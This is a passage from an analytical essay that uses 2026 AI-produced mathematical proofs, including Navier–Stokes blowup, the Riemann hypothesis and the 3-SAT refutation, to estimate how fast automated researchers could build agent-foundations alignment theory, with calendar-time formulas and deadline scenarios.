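Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The forced Navier–Stokes singularity took five years counting from the 2021 thesis, or thirteen counting from Hou and Luo. OpenAI's agents worked for less than four days of that time. The five-year count fits the historical range of one to six years for a result whose ingredients are already available. An infinitely fast agent team that joined in September would have saved only another 88 hours.

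A team that joined in 2021 might have saved most of the five years, but we can't tell from the run whether it would have. There is some evidence that it would, because the agents didn't need all the recent human work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before the thesis. This would be easier than the same test on general relativity, because the model would have far more text to learn from.

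It's also unclear how much the Navier–Stokes agents needed the Euler proof. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the two mathematicians', unlike the agents' own Euler proof. The Euler result may therefore have helped mainly by letting the staff decide where to send 10,000 agents, much as Ribet's theorem led Wiles to the conjecture he worked on. The rumour had a similar effect before the run began, although it was wrong about what had been solved. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it.

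People have since shortened the argument. On 27 November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) removed three of the construction's stages and replaced an infinite sum of corrections with a finite one, so some of the steps the agents had taken one after another were unnecessary. A week earlier, Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted a proof of blowup without any outside force, the version most mathematicians care about more, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). They posted it ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

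### Results that took far less labour

Four months before the Navier–Stokes run, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest possible number is *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

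OpenAI (2026) reports that the proof came from a general-purpose model, without a system for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and hadn't singled this one out. The square grid comes from numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and showed that suitable systems exist by using results well known to specialists in algebraic number theory.

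One of the main tools, Golod–Shafarevich theory, dates from 1964, so the ingredients had been available for about sixty years. But most people believed the conjecture and had little reason to look for a counterexample, especially in a distant branch of mathematics. The delay seems to have been much more a matter of waiting for somebody to try the right idea than of working through a long chain of steps. This fits the statistics on older conjectures, which have a roughly constant chance of being solved each year.

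The October result on 3-SAT is more useful for estimating a chain, because Anthropic published how much its model wrote. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods take fewer, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method's running time grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, so the hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

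A chain of reasoning can't be longer than the total work, so this one would have taken at most 56 hours at 70 tokens a second, even if a single agent had written all 14 million tokens in sequence. Based on the guesses behind the middle estimate of thinking speed, a person would need about 430 hours for the same line of thought, or eleven weeks of full-time work. The tokens would cost about $700 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. The whole refutation used about as many tokens as the average agent wrote in the Navier–Stokes run.

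| Result in 2026 | Agents | Output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | one model, no search system | – | – |
| Ten results by OpenAI's model Astra, August | – | about $2,000 worth in total | – |
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function, August | about 60 | 31 million tokens | – |
| Euler without a force, September | nearly 100 | – | about 50 |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | about 10,000 | 130 billion tokens | 88 |
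| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | – | 14 million tokens | – |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It works out at about $200 per result, and the ten results include answers to central questions about groups and operator algebras. The Navier–Stokes run cost more than 30,000 times as much. Part of the difference must be that some problems are harder, but OpenAI may also have spent more because it had 10,000 agents available and a rumour had given it reason to hurry. The number of agents it used therefore doesn't show how many the problem needed.

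OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the result, which the models reached on 18 October and translated into Lean the next day. We can't infer from a finishing date how long the work took, so the date puts no limit on the length of the chain. But the result shows how misleading a graph of future steps can be. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and earlier in October OpenAI had released a manuscript on four dimensions. Anyone planning the research in 2025 might reasonably have drawn a chain with one dimension after another, but the new proof dealt with all of them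 together.

### Two laboratories and one refutation

OpenAI published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic's paper describes the two efforts as independent and concurrent, so the laboratories clearly duplicated work. Without Anthropic's effort, the refutation would have arrived at most ten days later, after a wait of a quarter of a century. Having a second laboratory therefore added almost nothing to the speed of progress on this problem, though it also wasted very little money if each spent about $700.

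Other results of 2026 also came in pairs. Liu notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a slightly weaker disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which the company reported days after OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler singularity within a day of OpenAI's. Like the near-simultaneous discoveries in quantum mechanics, these pairs suggest that the last step wasn't the main delay. Progress may have depended on a sufficiently capable model, and once one existed, several groups could solve the problems quickly. If so, improving the models mattered more than running more copies of them.

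Some of the pairs have another explanation. OpenAI chose its targets after hearing a rumour about the competition, and anyone who worked on unit distances after 20 May knew that the conjecture was false. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are harder to explain this way. Still, nobody has reported running 10,000 agents of an older model on the same problem, so we don't know whether more agents could have made up for less ability.

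Duplication within a single run is harder to detect. The Navier–Stokes agents worked in separate groups by design, and two groups could easily have proved the same lemma. Passing insights between groups would have revealed some of this duplication, but only after both groups had done the work.

### The problems that stayed open

Developers announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the others. Liu describes an exception, OpenAI's October release, which contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted, or roughly nine per hundred. About half were unverified at the time, and within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700 problems posed by Erdős. The two problem sets differ too much for the figures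 to measure progress, but most attempts failed in both.

These failures matter for estimates of serial time because a problem with a long chain of steps is less likely to be solved in a few days, so the solved problems will mostly have short chains. The Kaplan–Meier method could correct for this, but only with a record of how much time and labour the agents spent on each of the roughly 3,600 other problems. Even then, we couldn't tell whether an attempt had failed because the chain was too long or because the model would never have found the idea. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask researchers to report failures along with the model and the date, so that others can repeat the attempt when a better model arrives.

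Someone who needs one particular theory also has less freedom than OpenAI had. OpenAI's staff moved agents to whichever Millennium problem looked most promising. The agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes in September, but the company announced no solution to the other five at the time. This wasn't a full attempt, because the agents left those problems early. A group that must answer one question by a certain date can't switch to an easier one, so one in eleven is a better starting guess for its chances than the record of announced successes.

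Liu provides the closest thing to a comparison between small and large efforts, a list of problems that a model failed to solve by itself but solved as part of a system of agents. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups. Rethlas, which runs the related model GPT-5.5 in a loop where one agent writes proofs and another checks them, found a correct proof in 44 minutes. GPT-5.5 Pro also found no solution to a combinatorics problem that Danus, a larger group of agents that share a graph of verified facts, solved in about five days.

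Liu helped to develop these systems and chose the examples, and the systems presumably used much more computation than the single models. The Rethlas case doesn't show that numbers help either, because its two agents take turns. They gain from having more serial time to continue the work and check it for mistakes.

OpenAI would have to repeat the run with fewer agents to find out how much the number of agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Suppose it used 100, with the same version of the model, the same Euler proof, and a copy of the internet from before the announcement. The table uses the duplication exponent λ to show how long 100 agents would take if 10,000 really need 88 hours. The costs assume 41 tokens a second per agent and GPT-6 Astra's prices.

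| Effect of adding agents | Time for 100 agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1 year | $6.5 million |
| λ = 3/4 | 4 months | $2.1 million |
| λ = 1/2 | 5 weeks | $650,000 |
| No benefit beyond 100 agents | 88 hours | $65,000 |

OpenAI could stop each attempt after 88 hours and still learn whether most of the 10,000 agents had been unnecessary. Because a single attempt might succeed or fail by luck, OpenAI would need perhaps ten, at a total cost of $650,000, a tenth of the price of the original run. This is close to the experiment Trammell proposed, on a problem now known to have an answer. No developer has published such a test for any of the 2026 proofs.

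## Whether a solved problem counts as foundational insight

The AI proofs of 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely, such as the unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem. In agent foundations, much of the work is finding the question. Lean can't check 10,000 agents' answers to what "if I took the other bill" means, because it only checks proofs of formal statements, and nobody can formalize that phrase without the missing concept. AI systems could therefore be extremely fast at answering precisely stated questions and still be slow at the kind of theory that Soares considers serial.

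### Solving problems and building theories

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers contrasted theory-builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics better, with problem-solvers, who want to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems. Grothendieck is an extreme example of the first and Erdős of the second. Gowers defended the problem-solvers against the charge that their subjects are collections of unrelated results. He argued that the important ideas in a subject like combinatorics are methods that work on many problems, such as choosing an arrangement at random when nobody can construct a good one, and that these ideas are seldom stated as theorems. If he is right, solving a problem can give a field new concepts, but only if somebody recognises the method in the proof and uses it again.

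William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) replaces the question of what mathematicians accomplish with the question of how they help people understand mathematics, as Sanderson (2026) recounts in *If math is more than proof*. Thurston had learned the difference from experience. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because they thought he was finishing it and partly because outsiders found his papers hard to learn from. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field grew.

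### A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex numbers *s*. Its important zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these real parts are all 1/2. The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to *x* can differ from the expected number. If Riemann was right, the difference is never much more than √*x*. A zero with real part 0.9 would cause differences of around *x*^0.9, which for *x* = 10²⁰ is a hundred million times larger than √*x*.

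Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis usually means one that sets a fixed limit below 1 on these real parts. If the limit were 0.9, zeros might still lie off Riemann's line, but none could have a real part above 0.9. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof, one of 377 results the company announced on 6 October. Radziwiłł told the magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

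Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Perhaps mathematicians overestimate how much new theory their problems need. They judge this largely from failed attempts, and an attempt can fail because a concept is missing or because it didn't combine existing concepts in the right way. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits this explanation well, since one of its main tools was about sixty years old. If agent foundations is in the same position, some of the concepts it seems to lack may be combinations of existing ideas.

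Or perhaps the proof needed no new concepts because mathematicians had spent 160 years developing the ones it used. It relied partly on techniques pioneered by Radziwiłł and Dunn, who are still active researchers, so most of the people who had worked on the hypothesis since 1859 didn't have them. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's model completed a long line of earlier work, and the result is much less encouraging for agent foundations, a young field with far fewer concepts to combine.

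The recent techniques favour the second explanation for this proof, but both can be partly true. Mathematicians may have needed a lot of theory and not noticed that they already had it. Either way, experts misjudged whether a famous problem needed new concepts. This is a reason to be less confident in Soares's guess that alignment may have to rebuild its concepts three times, though the true number could be higher or lower.

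### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which makes the same claim about functions that track primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean.

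Alpöge published no readable version of the claimed proof. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument and that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes him admitting that he couldn't produce anything readable.

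*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two easier steps. The hard estimate is that certain weighted sums over the primes hardly rise above √*x* throughout long stretches of numbers, however far out we look. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would push the sums well above √*x* somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero. The nontrivial zeros are also symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none can lie below 1/2.

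Alpöge and Claude used a large amount of existing theory to prove the estimate. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the release that the proof seemed to draw on the most powerful modern work in the Langlands program. Robert Langlands began this vast project in 1967 to connect the symmetries of solutions to equations with automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If these early impressions are right, the proof depended on theory that people spent half a century building. A model starting work in 1967 would have had to build that theory itself or find a proof that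 didn't need it.

The time Alpöge and Claude took is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI result related to one of his methods, and ends on 16 November. At the middle estimate of thinking speed, 33 times that of a person, those 41 days correspond to at most 3.7 years of human research. The range of 5 to 160 times gives seven months to 18 years. But Torres also cites a description of the work as lasting months. Three months would correspond to about eight years at the middle estimate and 40 years at the top of the range. At the top of the range, one of Soares's 25-year pieces could therefore have fitted into this project, but not into the Navier–Stokes run.

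These figures are upper limits because Claude didn't work continuously. Alpöge guided it, and some of the time went into writing Lean. We can't narrow the range because we have no count of agents or tokens.

The guidance seems to have mattered. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes writes that this result, unlike other recent ones, appears to have needed the expertise of the person directing the model. In August, about 60 agents had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that they found a weaker result about the zeta function. But by October Alpöge had OpenAI's new result to work with, and perhaps a better model. Nobody has repeated the successful attempt without him, so we don't know how much time his choices saved.

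### Digestion as a second clock

Digestion is the work people do to understand why a machine-found proof is true. It can take much longer than finding the proof, because it has to happen at human speed.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes the first day of this process for a problem he had left open. Two players who can't communicate play many copies at once of a game they sometimes lose, and the problem is to find how quickly their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved a slow rate of decline for players who share entangled quantum particles. OpenAI's model started from where his paper ended and proved the exponential decline he had hoped for. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he didn't know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. He spent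 an hour asking ChatGPT questions and ended up frustrated.

People have understood other results of 2026 at very different speeds.

| Result | Announced | State of human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum parallel repetition | 1 August | After one day, an expert could not say why the approach made sense |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | After 13 days, experts had unpacked the proof and were working out what it meant |
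| Euler singularity without a force | 20 November | Readable proof on release |
| Navier–Stokes singularity without a force | 20 November | Strategy broadly clear on release, but no proper write-up |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | After 12 days, a short version still left the main estimate unproved |

A proof can be hard to understand even if it has a human author. Alpöge worked on the last three results in the table, which Tao ranked in that order from most to least digested. Whether the ideas are familiar may matter more. OpenAI named no human author when it announced the quasi-Riemann proof, but specialists made sense of it within two weeks, partly because two of them had invented some of its techniques.

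Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after several independently written programs had accepted it, but left the explanation of the proof's ideas to mathematicians. By then Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had posted a 164-page guide that he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini. He expanded it to 265 pages the next day, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

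On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. This suggests that much of the original was unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted, so its size is a poor guide to how many steps the result needs. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians attending Thorne's talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that assumes the hardest arithmetic bound.

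Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's prediction that distilling the ideas will take years. If it takes two years, that will be about 18 times as long as the 41 days in Alpöge's timeline. It could go faster, because AI can help with explanations as well as proofs, and thirteen groups could each take one of Rubinstein's hypotheses. But a computer's check may not cover the written argument that people are studying. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the written one.

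Time spent understanding a result delays the next one only if the next one depends on that understanding. Agents can build on a Lean theorem without knowing why it is true. But Alpöge says that simple new ideas from a toy version of the problem led him and Claude to their main construction. He could steer Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem because he had understood the toy version.

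### When a solution stops a problem from being useful

Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao warned that a solution produced mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. The problem has little practical importance, because engineers can already simulate fluids well enough to forecast the weather. Its value to mathematicians lay mainly in what they would learn by solving it. Tao had hoped that AI would help them solve it in a way that led to further progress.

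Thurston's experience with foliations shows that this can happen even when a person writes the proofs. It hasn't happened to the famous problems of 2026 so far. People simplified the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs within weeks, and the crowd in Cambridge was still interested. The danger is greater for less famous problems, since few specialists will study any one of 377 results that arrived on the same day. Yuen also points out that a researcher can't easily replace a favourite problem once a machine has solved it.

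De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reply that an answer is not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. Mathematicians used to need some of the key ideas to write a very complicated logical proof, so a logical proof usually came with an intelligible one. Now a company can publish a logical proof without an intelligible one. On this view, the Navier–Stokes problem is still partly open, and people can go on learning from it.

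Ideas that people can understand but that lack a complete proof can also hold a field back. De Toffoli and Duede cite Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's complaint about Thurston's own later work on three-dimensional spaces. Thurston had an important insight, but Jaffe and Quinn considered his proofs too incomplete for others to build on.

But their distinction doesn't give anyone a reason to do the remaining work. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. A proof usually begins with its definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem that calls for it, often because a simpler idea has just failed. Yuen wanted something close to this and didn't get it. Motivated explanations would also record which ideas depended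 on which failures, information that a graph of finished theorems lacks.

Avigad (2026) argues in *The Future of Mathematics* that if AI can solve the old problems, mathematicians can attempt harder ones and spend more time deciding which questions and concepts are worth having. This is a good plan as long as people are better than AI at choosing concepts.

### Whether AI has invented a concept

In October, Avigad thought that people were still better than AI systems. He credits the mathematician Matthew Ballard with observing that AI systems had solved open problems by combining existing techniques. The systems can draw on the whole literature and try countless variations. Avigad attributes part of the limitation to training, which rewards a step only if the whole attempt succeeds. He expects this training to produce extraordinary cleverness but possibly little creativity, though he says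 that may soon change.

He published this the day before OpenAI announced the quasi-Riemann proof, which fits his description very well. The full Riemann proof is harder to classify. Decades ago, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. He used polynomials with repeated roots, such as (*x* − 2)³, which has the root 2 three times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of about √*X* "theta lifts", where *X* is the length of the sum over primes. A theta lift turns an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another.

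Theta lifts are old, so Avigad could count the chain of lifts as one more combination. But Cauchy also used an old tool to define the limit, and his definition gave calculus a new foundation. By Gowers's standard, the chain becomes an important idea if other mathematicians use it on other problems, and it is too early to know whether they will. For now, the evidence that Claude invented something is mostly the word of Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Kakaes reports that the outline in his announcement makes no sense to experts.

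Even if Claude did invent a concept, it had a precise problem to guide it. It could try a construction, see whether the estimate followed, and discard the construction if it didn't. A well-posed problem can also lead people to a new framework, as the Weil conjectures did for Grothendieck. When METR asked models for new tests of AI ability, the models had to decide what was worth measuring, and none of their designs was useful. That task was closer to the situation in agent foundations than Claude's was.

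### No Lean for definitions

Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong, but it accepts almost any definition that is grammatically valid. In the example of the agent with the five- and ten-dollar bills, someone could define "what I would get if I took the other bill" as zero. Lean would accept this definition even though it is useless, and a computer could then use it to produce correct proofs that every choice the agent makes is the best one available, for any number of bills.

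Researchers have tried to get computers to judge concepts since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM began with simple ideas about sets, made new concepts from them and scored the results with rules about what is interesting. It reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but then its concepts got worse. Lenat concluded that the rules he had written for the early concepts didn't suit the later ones, which would have needed new rules.

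Shorter proofs might be a better sign of a good concept. If a new definition lets a computer rewrite a large library of Lean proofs in half the space, it has probably captured something real, and agents could run this test thousands of times a day. But the test favours concepts that help with theorems people already have. Avigad's example of a concept it would miss is Riemann's general idea of a curved space with any number of dimensions. The lecture in which Riemann introduced it appeared in print in 1868, and Felix Klein remembered that young mathematicians of the time found much of it dark and difficult. Einstein needed its geometry for general relativity 44 years later, which is too long for a training run to wait before rewarding a choice of concepts.

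Agent foundations has few theorems to shorten, so its researchers rely more on examples where everyone agrees about the answer. For instance, a good account of "if I took the other bill" should make an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill take the ten. This example rules out the definition that always gives zero, but not one that reads the number printed on the bill. Reading the number works here but doesn't help when two agents bargain. Each further example rules out more bad definitions, but somebody has to think of the examples and be sure of the answers. Even then, an excellent judge can reject a good definition, as Gödel did with Church's definition of computability.

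## Putting the numbers together for alignment theory

The calendar time for a theory is the thinking time divided by *s*, plus the waits. To compare cases, it helps to write the waits as a fraction *w* of the *C* years that people would need for the longest chain. The number of years is then

*C*(1 − *w*)/*s* + *Cw*

One of Soares's 25-year pieces would take 2.5 years with *s* = 10 and no waits. If half the chain is waiting, the thinking takes 1.25 years and the waits still take 12.5, for a total of 13.75 years. With *s* = 50 and a tenth of the chain spent waiting, the piece takes 0.45 + 2.5 = 2.95 years.

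| Thinking speed, *s* | Years with no waits | Years if a tenth is waits | Years if half is waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 13.75 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 12.75 |
| Infinite | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The waits take longer than the thinking when *w* exceeds 1/(*s* + 1). At the middle estimate of 33 times human speed, this threshold is 3 per cent of the chain, or about nine months in 25 years. Three training runs of three months each would reach it.

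With a 25-year chain, *s* = 33 and a tenth of the chain spent waiting, the theory takes 3.2 years. To compare the inputs, the table varies them one at a time from these values.

| Input | Range | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waits | 0 to 50 per cent | 9 months to 12.9 years |
| Length of the chain | 6 to 50 years | 9 months to 6.4 years |
| Thinking speed | 160 down to 5 | 2.6 to 7 years |

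The share of waits, *w*, matters most here, but its range is a guess because nobody has measured it for theoretical work. If Altair is right that agent foundations already has the facts it needs, *w* could be close to zero, and the uncertainty about speed would then matter most.

The number of researchers doesn't appear in the formula, so extra people or copies help only if they reduce *C*, for example by guessing a concept before the failures that would have led to it.

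### A theory needed by year five

Suppose automated researchers arrive in year 3 and people need the theory by year 5. If people have worked on the right chain from the start, they have done 3 of its 25 years of work. The automated researchers must do the other 22 in two years, so *s* must be at least 11.

That leaves no time for waiting. If *B* of the remaining years are spent waiting, the machines must do 22 − *B* years of thinking in 2 − *B* years.

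| Waiting after year 3 | Thinking speed needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 6 months | 14 |
| 1 year | 21 |
| 18 months | 41 |
| 23 months | 241 |
| 2 years | no speed is enough |

If a tenth of the remaining 22 years is waiting, those 2.2 years alone make the theory late, however fast the AI runs. At 33 times human speed, the theory is on time only if the waits total no more than about 16 months.

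An extra year helps much more after the machines arrive than before. If their arrival and the deadline both move back by a year, people do one more year of the chain and the required speed falls from 11 to 10.5. If only the deadline moves, the machines have three years instead of two, and the required speed falls to 7.3. Governments or companies that can delay dangerous AI only once should therefore prefer to do it when automated researchers are already working on the theory. Soares's doubt about a late rush applies here too, since he doesn't expect anyone to stop at the last moment.

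### Does human work add or multiply?

On these figures, three years of human work only reduce the required speed from 12.5 to 11. Some people conclude that alignment research done today hardly matters. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Gietelink Oldenziel traces this conclusion to an "additive" model, in which alignment needs a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. In his "multiplicative" model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they can direct and judge the work. What they learn today therefore makes all the later AI work more productive, by a factor of ten in his illustration.

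In the deadline example, whether early human work also speeds up the machines' research can decide whether the theory is finished on time. Suppose the machines think ten times as fast as people, with no waits. Under the additive model, three years of human work leave 22 years of the chain, which take the machines 2.2 years. Without the human work they would need 2.5 years, so it saves less than four months and the theory is late either way. But if those three years also taught people to steer the machines away from some dead ends, raising the useful speed from 10 to 15, the machines would finish in about a year and a half. Even a 10 per cent gain in speed would be enough to meet the deadline.

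One commenter in the same thread doubts that supervision will be a bottleneck for long and recommends working on oversight methods, which would let companies use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe and would help with everyone's problems at once. A sceptic replied that nobody can measure that risk without the kind of fundamental progress this approach was meant to replace. Another reader supports the multiplicative view from experience, finding language models useful only on questions whose answers the reader almost knows already, because otherwise it is too hard to tell good answers from convincing bad ones. This experience was with 2025 models, but unfamiliar definitions are still hard to judge.

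Another, more practical suggestion in the thread is to spend a few years turning problems that AI can't speed up into problems it can. In the formula, this moves years out of the part that stays at human speed. Someone who spends three years turning a vague question about agents into a list of precise requirements might save far more than three years.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can be worth having, because people can use it to direct future AIs that do research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which humans alone have little chance of making practical soon.

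Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to choose to run the agents on the unfinished theory, so its authors should make it credible to the leaders of AI companies. John Wentworth disagreed because he expected outsiders to be able to buy access to nearly the best models and do the work themselves. A third commenter said the companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research. Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought short timelines cut the value of such research by a factor of about ten. The additive model gives the same factor at *s* = 10, where a year of human work saves a tenth of a year later. He also worried that a flawed programme could entrench bad ideas in the AIs that continue it. In that case human work would still multiply what the AIs do, but by a factor below one, which would reduce it.

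### What agent foundations has done so far

Agent foundations has a short record of its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released a research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein on 23 December 2014 (MIRI 2014). It included the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove. The main answer so far is logical induction, and Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the steps that led to it.

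He began in June 2013 with a method for combining probabilities. In December he described his proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. They worked on the proposal together, then gave it up because it responded badly to some new evidence.

In August 2014, after a visit to MIRI, Garrabrant set a test for any replacement. Given a long list of statements whose truth looks random to any fast program, such as "the first digit of this enormous number is 1", a good method should settle on the right frequency, which is about 30 per cent in this example. He and his group failed for six months before he found a clumsy method that passed. He then noticed that, unlike an earlier method of Demski's, it might never settle on a probability for any single statement. He spent most of the next year looking for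 a method that would pass the test and also settle on a probability for each statement.

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that the two goals were cases of a single condition. If the probabilities are treated as market prices that change every day, no gambler with limited starting money should be able to win without limit by betting at them. One kind of gambler could exploit a market that failed the frequency test, and another could exploit one whose probabilities never became consistent. Garrabrant and his colleague Jessica Taylor worked out the core of the theory the same day. They and others spent six more months tidying it up, and for much of that time they weren't sure whether to make it public.

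The chain took 32 months from the first idea, or 18 months from the test. It needed no experiments. Only a few people worked on it, and Garrabrant was full-time at MIRI only from December 2015. At 33 times human speed, the 32 months would shrink to about one month. A lucky guess might also have shortened the work, because arguments that link probability to betting are many decades old and somebody could have started there.

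Infra-Bayesianism has taken longer. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of possible worlds and learns which one it is in, but the usual guarantees hold only if the real world is on the list. An agent smaller than its world can't count on that. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework in which, roughly speaking, the agent considers whole sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case in each set. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Kosoy in March of that year as having started alignment research about five years earlier. The framework's first public account, by Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, came out in August 2020. (Diffractor is Appel.)

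The later steps clearly depended on this one. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* dates "infra-Bayesian physicalism", which applies the framework to agents that are part of the world they reason about, to November 2021. The forum's topic page *Agent foundations* lists a revised version by Marcus Ogren from April 2025. The framework took about four years to appear, and the next two steps took another four and a half. The 2020 introduction now calls its own notation obsolete and recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

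A lack of people may explain some of the delay. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to add a third researcher to her group, which consisted of her and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The appeal raised nothing. The group had three main areas of work: how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents deal with one another. With two people, at least one of these usually has to wait. Money could remove that wait, so it isn't strictly part of the longest chain.

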